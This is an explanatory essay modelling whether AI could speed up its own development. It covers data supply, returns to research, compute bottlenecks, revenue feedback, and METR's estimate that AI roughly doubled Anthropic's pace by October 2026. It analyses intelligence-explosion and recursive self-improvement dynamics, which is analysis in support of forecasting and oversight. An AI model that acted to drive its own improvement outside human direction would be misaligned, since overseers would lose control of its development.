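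People also learn from their senses. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues in 아시아경제 that children become intelligent by interacting with the physical world, not by reading trillions of words. Measured in raw signals, a person may receive more data than a language model. On Moravec's figures, one retina detects edges and motion about 4 × 10¹⁵ times in 20 years of waking life, while Llama 3's training text takes up about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. But people who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so sight alone cannot explain how people learn from so much less text than a model.

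People may have inherited, through evolution, some of what they would otherwise have to learn, but Mahoney estimates that the brain's genetic description is only about a megabyte. That is enough to specify a good learning method, but far too little to store the contents of a large library.

The comparison with humans is not entirely fair, because a language model learns facts about thousands of subjects that no single person knows. Learning a fact requires a source for it, but reasoning seems to need much less data than today's models use. The human example shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how to build a machine that does it. Closing the whole 15,000-fold gap would offset about eleven years of growth in training sets at the historical rate, and a tenfold improvement would offset about two and a half years.

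*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data among the inputs that could hold back AI progress, but it also cites research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as enlarging the dataset. If that continues, developers will be able to keep training better models on a fixed stock of text.

### Neither a ceiling nor a floor

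Nothing guarantees that machine intelligence will grow at least as fast as the world's stored information. Even doubling the amount of good text has a modest effect unless the developer also pays for a larger model.

The amount of stored information does not set a limit on machine intelligence. Training sets have grown much faster than stored information, and capabilities have kept rising as developers added rewritten text and tasks with checkable answers. The scaling law also suggests that running out of web text would be only a mild constraint. With 100 trillion tokens, the law's data term falls to 0.016, so unlimited further text of the same kind would lower the loss by less than 1%. However, that much data is far beyond the range of the original experiments, and a small difference in loss could matter for rare skills.

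The firmer limit is still information that nobody has recorded, such as whether an untested drug works. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from their own observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the real world. Useful data would then grow only as fast as laboratories and instruments could produce it, however much data the world stored.

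## Whether research on AI pays back enough to feed itself

If most algorithmic progress has the same effect as a larger dataset, a developer who is short of text can make up for it with research. Whether AI could drive its own progress depends on how much each additional unit of research improves the algorithms. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, progress sped up as long as each doubling of efficiency took less than twice the work of the one before. Economists have a standard equation for this condition, and several groups have tried to estimate the values in it.

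### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. With R for research effort, and leaving out a constant:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. With λ = 1, twice the effort produces discoveries twice as fast. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent 1 − β measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. With β = 0, a fixed team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β above 0, that percentage falls as A rises, because the team has already found the easier ideas.

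Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives the returns to research, r:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

When growth is steady, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

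### What Moore's law cost in research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from that work that β is above 0 in traditional industries, so steady progress needs ever more research. According to Thorstad, chip research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings of transistor counts over those 43 years, so r was roughly 5.

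If chip makers had kept their research effort fixed at its 1971 level, then with λ = 1 and r = 5, each doubling of transistor counts would have taken 15% longer than the last. If the first had taken two years, the tenth would have taken seven, and the industry would have managed about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21. The steady pace of Moore's law therefore depended on research effort growing exponentially. Anyone who expects machine intelligence to follow the same curve has to explain where the growing effort will come from.

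An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but progress that feeds itself fizzles out only if β is above λ. In chip research, β was well below λ. Progress still didn't explode, because better chips added few researchers to the teams that designed the next ones.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research those chips can do, R is proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes:

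dA/dt = k · A^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with m = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when m > 1, which happens when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate for software efficiency in 2025.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
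|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| 3rd | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 5th | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10th | 7.2 years | 6 months | 1.4 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| Type of growth | slower than exponential | exponential | hyperbolic, infinite after 3.4 years |

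The three cases are hard to tell apart after a year because efficiency has doubled about twice in each. But the long-run outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1, so an estimate of r is useful only if it is fairly precise.

A value above 1 implies acceleration, but not necessarily infinite growth at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent models inspired by economics make infinite growth look easier than it is. Infinite growth would require the time for each pass through the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

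The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to 0 at the physical limits of fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson hold r constant before that point because many technologies have followed such a pattern. For decades, for example, the prices of transistors and solar panels fell by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This evidence is indirect, since it mostly concerns production rather than research, and they list a constant r among the assumptions most likely to undermine their analysis.

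### How fast algorithms have improved

Calculating r requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the rise in capability extra training compute can explain and credit the rest to algorithms, so any error about compute carries over into the estimate for algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth that labour and capital don't account for.

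Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Forethought reports this as efficiency doubling every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A simpler check gives a similar rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months.

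These figures cover pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates that also include later training are higher and vary more. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the improvement at 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho put it at 10-fold in 2026. The estimates differ partly because outsiders have little reliable information about the training compute of models released since 2024.

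The rate also seems to depend on model size. In a second 2025 paper on AI progress, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An average across scales would then overstate what developers could gain if their training runs stopped growing.

Other kinds of software have improved at very different speeds. In studies by OpenAI, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. In a broad survey of algorithms, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. AI software has mostly improved faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, but the record of algorithms in general doesn't guarantee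 that it will continue to.

### Estimates of r

In 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r in five fields. For each field, they compared growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, their measure of research. Eth and Davidson collected these results and added rougher estimates for software in general and for hardware.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
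|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning Atari-style games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware, long run | about 7 |

The method can be rough, as it is for algorithms in general. Efficiency in the typical family of algorithms rose 28% a year on problems with large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew about 7% a year, so the estimate is 28 divided by 7, or 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this estimate because most of those people were not trying to improve algorithms.

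The estimate for image recognition matters more, because that field is closest to today's AI. Its 5th to 95th percentile range includes both values that would make progress fizzle and values that would make it explode. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Counting researchers also ignores any change in their average quality.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures upwards. They thought r might be up to twice as high because methods applied after training, such as better scaffolding, multiply the gains from better training. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they reduced to between 0.5 and 2 for research on a fixed stock of chips, where developers could not keep running more and larger experiments. Both upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements,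 and the case for r above 1 is much weaker without them.

A count of researchers also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, the other main input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) instead uses growth rates from AI laboratories. In logarithmic terms, efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and computing power by 1.3. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff alone gives a return, r, of 1.3. If computing power provides two thirds of the research effort and staff one third, effort grew by 1.15 a year and r falls to just under 1. If computing power then stops growing, AI can add only to the staff's third of the effort, and the effective return is about a third of that value.

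Evidence from 2026 has not raised these estimates. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the one before, and concluded from a model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends on how much harder ideas are getting to find, since r was still about 5 in chip research, where ideas also became harder to find.

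### A condition for the whole loop

So far AI has entered the equation only as a larger supply of labour. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues built a more general model in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves the algorithms. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that competing definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused much confusion. The paper therefore covers only self-sustaining acceleration.

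The model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms make the next discovery easier or harder, as in Jones's equation. In the second, which they call the core loop, efficiency raises AI capabilities (C) and capabilities speed up research. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Writing e(Y, X) for the percentage change in Y caused by a 1% change in X, and Ȧ for the rate of discovery dA/dt, progress accelerates if:

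e(Ȧ, A) + e(Ȧ, C) · e(C, A) > 1

The first term is 1 − β. If β is 0.4, for example, the first loop contributes 0.6 and the core loop must contribute more than 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, a 1% gain in capabilities must then speed up discovery by more than 0.2%.

The condition is easier to test if research effort R is the only channel through which AI affects discovery. It then becomes:

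r · e(R, C) · e(C, A) > 1

The earlier result is a special case. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles effort, the last two terms multiply to 1, and r has to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of the three terms:

1. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power had each grown about threefold a year.
2. They measured capabilities by the ECI, defining C as e raised to the power of the score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which gives e(C, A) = 6.5.
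3. The remaining term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

To see how close reality is, they started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown clearly that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is:

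4^(1/16) = 1.09

The gain is 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines one model's productivity gain with another model's score.

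The threshold is uncertain. The table uses their figures of threefold growth in research effort and 6.5 points, and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Doubling time | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 21 months | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 9 months | 0.8 | 18% |
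| 3-fold (pretraining, central estimate) | 8 months | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 7 months | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process, highest estimate) | 4 months | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. The 6.5 points could also be too high. Converting the results of Ho and colleagues' study of LLaMA models to the public ECI scale gives about 4.6 points, which would raise the 15% threshold to 22%. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold today, and it doesn't show how far below.

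The return per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR found in November that AI probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which also suggests a rising return. An average over 16 points would understate the current return if most of the gain came from the latest models.

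Money adds another loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these raise capabilities again. With this loop included, progress can accelerate even if the core loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of the calibration mainly for simplicity, but also because they expect larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### Why acceleration might be brief

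Passing the threshold once would not guarantee that progress stays above it. AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary steps whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each of two steps takes half the compute. If AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45% and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if the second step took no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress therefore speeds up while AI improves the second step, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the first, a pattern that has been called a growth spurt.

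An experiment by Tom Cunningham and others at METR found that returns diminished in this way. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a task that people had already optimised heavily, so it may not apply to more open research.

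Acceleration might also stay narrow. An AI could become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, including parts of its own training, without becoming equally good at other work in the economy. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, perhaps without speeding up the growth of broad machine intelligence.

### Naam's larger gap

Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, since 0.154 is 1.8 times 0.087, the logarithmic gain behind their 9%. Both estimates imply that the loop is too weak at present, but a 1.8-fold increase could be fairly easy to achieve, which is probably not true of a tenfold one.

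Two adjustments can account for the whole difference. The first is a lower estimate of how much AI helps. Technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, rather than fourfold. The second is that research also depends on computing power, so making staff more productive doesn't raise the whole research effort by the same factor. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour provides a third of the effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

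| Gain in staff productivity over 16 ECI points | How much stronger the loop must be if the gain applies to all research effort | How much stronger if labour is a third of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7 times | 22 times |

Naam may have reached his range another way, but the table shows that it doesn't require a different theory. Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output rises less than the uplift on human tasks, so their 9% is best read as an upper estimate of the average return since early 2025, and a gap of fivefold or more is at least as plausible as one of 1.8-fold.

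Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, but Naam expects diminishing returns at every step, even if AI does all the research and coding itself. In October, he extended this argument to large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that parallel agents finish many problems sooner but add little on harder ones, and that models of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than experiments have found. In Jones's equation, this would mean λ is well below 1 for copies of the same AI. A lower λ directly reduces r, so the claim would matter a great deal if it held for AI research in general. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like.

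### Diminishing returns and the choice of axes

Counting diminishing returns step by step can mislead, because capability has no natural unit and whether a fitted curve flattens depends on the scales of its axes. The ECI rises by the same number of points each time efficiency doubles, so its curve flattens when plotted against efficiency itself, and returns appear to diminish steeply. But if each ECI point raises research productivity by a constant percentage, the next curve in the loop bends upwards and can cancel the flattening exactly. Counting only the flattening would then understate the strength of the loop.

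The strength of the loop does not depend on the scale used to measure capability, provided that every step uses the same one. Replacing C with its square doubles e(C, A) from 6.5 to 13 and halves e(R, C), so their product is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues note that their condition has this property. Naam's estimate would have it too if he used one measure of capability throughout the loop, but not if he took the steepness of one step from one benchmark and the next from another.

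The surest way around the problem is to measure the loop by how much more algorithmic progress a laboratory makes when its algorithms improve or its research effort grows, which doesn't require putting a number on intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on the share any company spends on running agents.

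## Whether progress can speed up without more chips, experiments and time

Extra research labour speeds up AI progress only as far as the rest of the process allows. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and for 10 of them the researchers wait for a training run that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days. If AI does that work a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over 10 days. With s for the share of time that cannot be shortened and k for the speed-up of everything else:

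overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 1/10, the overall speed-up is 5.3 for k = 10 and 9.2 for k = 100, and it never passes 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The ceiling rises if AI can also take over some of the slow work. Cutting the unavoidable share from 10% to 5% doubles the ceiling to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model of research labour in which better technology both gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could remain even if AI could do every task.

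### Substitutes and complements

The 100-day example also assumes that every project needs the same experiments, but researchers who think harder might need fewer. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

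A standard formula turns σ into a forecast. With K for computing power, L for thinking labour and equal weights on both:

research effort = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table starts with K and L at 1 and then raises only L.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
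| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Tom Davidson works through the second row in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Progress could not keep accelerating forever, but at that speed ten years of progress would take only four months.

### What four laboratories' spending suggests

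In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that computing and labour are strong substitutes.

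Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by how many experiments a laboratory could run on models almost as large as the best ones, since researchers may have to test ideas at that size. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Suppose a calculation halves in price while the largest models come to need eight times as many calculations. A frontier-sized experiment then costs four times as much. The laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Judged by the price of a calculation, it looks as if they bought more computing because it got cheaper, but judged by the price of an experiment, it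 looks as if they paid more because they could not do without it.

Neither estimate is firm, since there are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for training in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio were constant, but a disagreement this large gives little confidence that it was. The first estimate rests on better data, but it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, which would make the inputs weak complements.

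Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, a software explosion is implausible, because it would require conditions under which human researchers alone could have produced one. This conclusion assumes that better software adds researchers but not experiments. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given capability. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Under the frontier measure, better software doesn't add experiments, because a test at frontier scale always takes the same share of the chips. So the dispute is partly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

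Ho and Whitfill used the middle case, σ = 1, when they cut the returns to research by two thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. By their figures, if computing power provides two thirds of research effort and stops growing, labour has to grow about 32-fold a year to keep effort rising at its recent rate. Better software on fixed chips has supplied nothing close to that growth. A one-time jump in labour could still matter a great deal, since a millionfold increase would raise effort 100-fold.

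They add that Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can go on at once. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries have to come after others. Besides randomising computing budgets, they suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. That test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

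### Algorithms that need scale

Growth in computing may have produced much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. By one well-known estimate, training a language model became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for that gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements individually made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change in the model's basic design, accounted for only a 7.9-fold gain.

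They then trained two designs at several sizes. The older was the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, and the newer was the transformer, the basis of today's language models. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At a stricter level it needed a twenty-ninth. The advantage kept growing with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training runs of 2023:

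352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factors are rounded. Measured logarithmically, the first two account for 88% of the gain, and both depend on the scale of training. A developer limited to small training runs might see only a 20-fold improvement over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement from Moore's law.

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. The total is also a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But if the pattern holds, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not expect algorithms to keep improving at the historical rate.

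Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If training compute T is 100, raising algorithmic efficiency A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further adds nothing until the developer buys more chips. On a more hopeful reading of the evidence, researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected larger computers every year. With fixed hardware, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as many university groups do now. We cannot tell from past data how many such methods exist.

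### How long each round takes

Even with plenty of chips, developers have to test an improvement, build it into a new model and train that model before it can help find the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this loop with four quantities. Gain is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult, and delay is the time before an improvement starts to help research. The first three give a reproduction number:

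reproduction number = closure × gain / hardening

This number works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor. If it is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. With a closure of 0.5, a gain of 6 and a hardening of 2, the number is 1.5.

Delay doesn't change the reproduction number, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. In this example, the effect grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however many researchers and chips there are. That limits growth to 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles, compared with 130-fold with monthly cycles. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number.

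Hardening can also end a period of acceleration. As AI approaches the limit of current methods, hardening rises and the number falls below 1, unless someone discovers a new approach. Burtsev simulated how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence, with a delay of half a year.

| Feedback from AI to research | Years from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
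| Weak, with the number always below 1 | 53 |
| Moderate, with the number briefly above 1 | 12 |
| Very strong | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values for gain, closure and hardening to illustrate different cases, and nobody has measured them, so the years are not forecasts. The second row still shows that feedback can save decades without ever becoming self-sustaining.

### Smaller experiments and shorter training runs

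In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware and long training runs would slow a software explosion, but doubt that either would stop it. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, so AI researchers might learn most of what they need from small tests. With so much labour available, they could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand, run only the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on prompting and scaffolding, which need little computing power.

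If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that this helps only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that looks modest in a small test may bring much larger gains at full size, as the transformer did. However, their own experiments partly ease this worry, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing very small models of several sizes.

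Eth and Davidson imagine a developer whose training run takes two months and who then gains a 30-fold improvement in efficiency. The developer could use a factor of 3 to cut the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If every generation repeated this, the runs would take 60, 20, 6.7 and 2.2 days, and an endless series would total only 90 days. Training time therefore has no fixed minimum. But efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, and at that rate a 30-fold gain takes about three years. Runs could shrink as quickly as in the example only if research had already sped up enormously, so shorter runs could hardly start an intelligence explosion, though they could sustain one.

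### Revenue that buys more chips

In practice, developers keep buying more chips, partly with revenue from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this financial feedback loop adds to that of the research loop, and that progress keeps accelerating on its own if the total is above 1.

They did not estimate the money loop, but their figures allow a rough attempt. Each year, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold and the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points, so revenue has grown about 7.6% per point. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that growth, 0.073, by their 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold rise in training compute gives about 0.5. On the same scale, the research loop comes to about 0.6 if staff productivity rose fourfold and that gain applies to all research effort, or 0.2 if labour is only a third of that effort. Together the two loops come to between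 0.7 and 1, much closer to the threshold than the research loop alone. Computing power bought for experiments would add more. But the estimate attributes all the revenue growth to better models, when some of it came from customers adopting existing ones.

The money loop works only while developers can turn money into running chips. Factories, power plants and data centres take years to build, and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Capital is also a limit because laboratories pay for much of their computing with investors' money, which depends on expectations as well as revenue. If spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would also be limited by the size of the world economy within about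 six years.

How much these limits matter depends on how fast the software improves. Burtsev supposes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of human-level AI. World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a hundredfold rise takes just under five years. The hardware would be ready in time in the table's 12-year scenario. In the scenario that takes less than six months, the software would be ready years before the hardware, unless developers already had a large surplus of chips.

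### Speed limit or input

AI has so far progressed faster than chips have improved, because developers also spent more and found better algorithms. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI could probably still speed up research for a while by making labour abundant and wasting fewer experiments. Whether that acceleration could sustain itself depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to determine this.

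Hardware matters more to AI progress as the other inputs become plentiful. A laboratory with few researchers can gain a great deal by adding more. Once it can run millions of AI researchers, another million would add little unless there are chips to test their ideas. The growth of computing power could then largely determine the pace of progress, and it would depend on how fast companies can build and power data centres. That rate need not match the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

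## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI to do the research. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

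### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists in detail the data they received, which included test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

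The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. From October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

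METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. This means that the rest of the process must have sped up by more than 1.9 times, because part of all progress comes from compute. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware and spending have supplied about 55% of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms about 45%. If hardware and spending kept their usual pace, algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast as before:

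0.55 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.9

Yearly efficiency gains would have risen from threefold to 27-fold. This estimate is rough, and it counts better training data as an improvement in algorithms. But it shows why METR considered a clear acceleration surprising unless some other input had grown a great deal.

METR suggests that this input is AI labour, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

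Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks.

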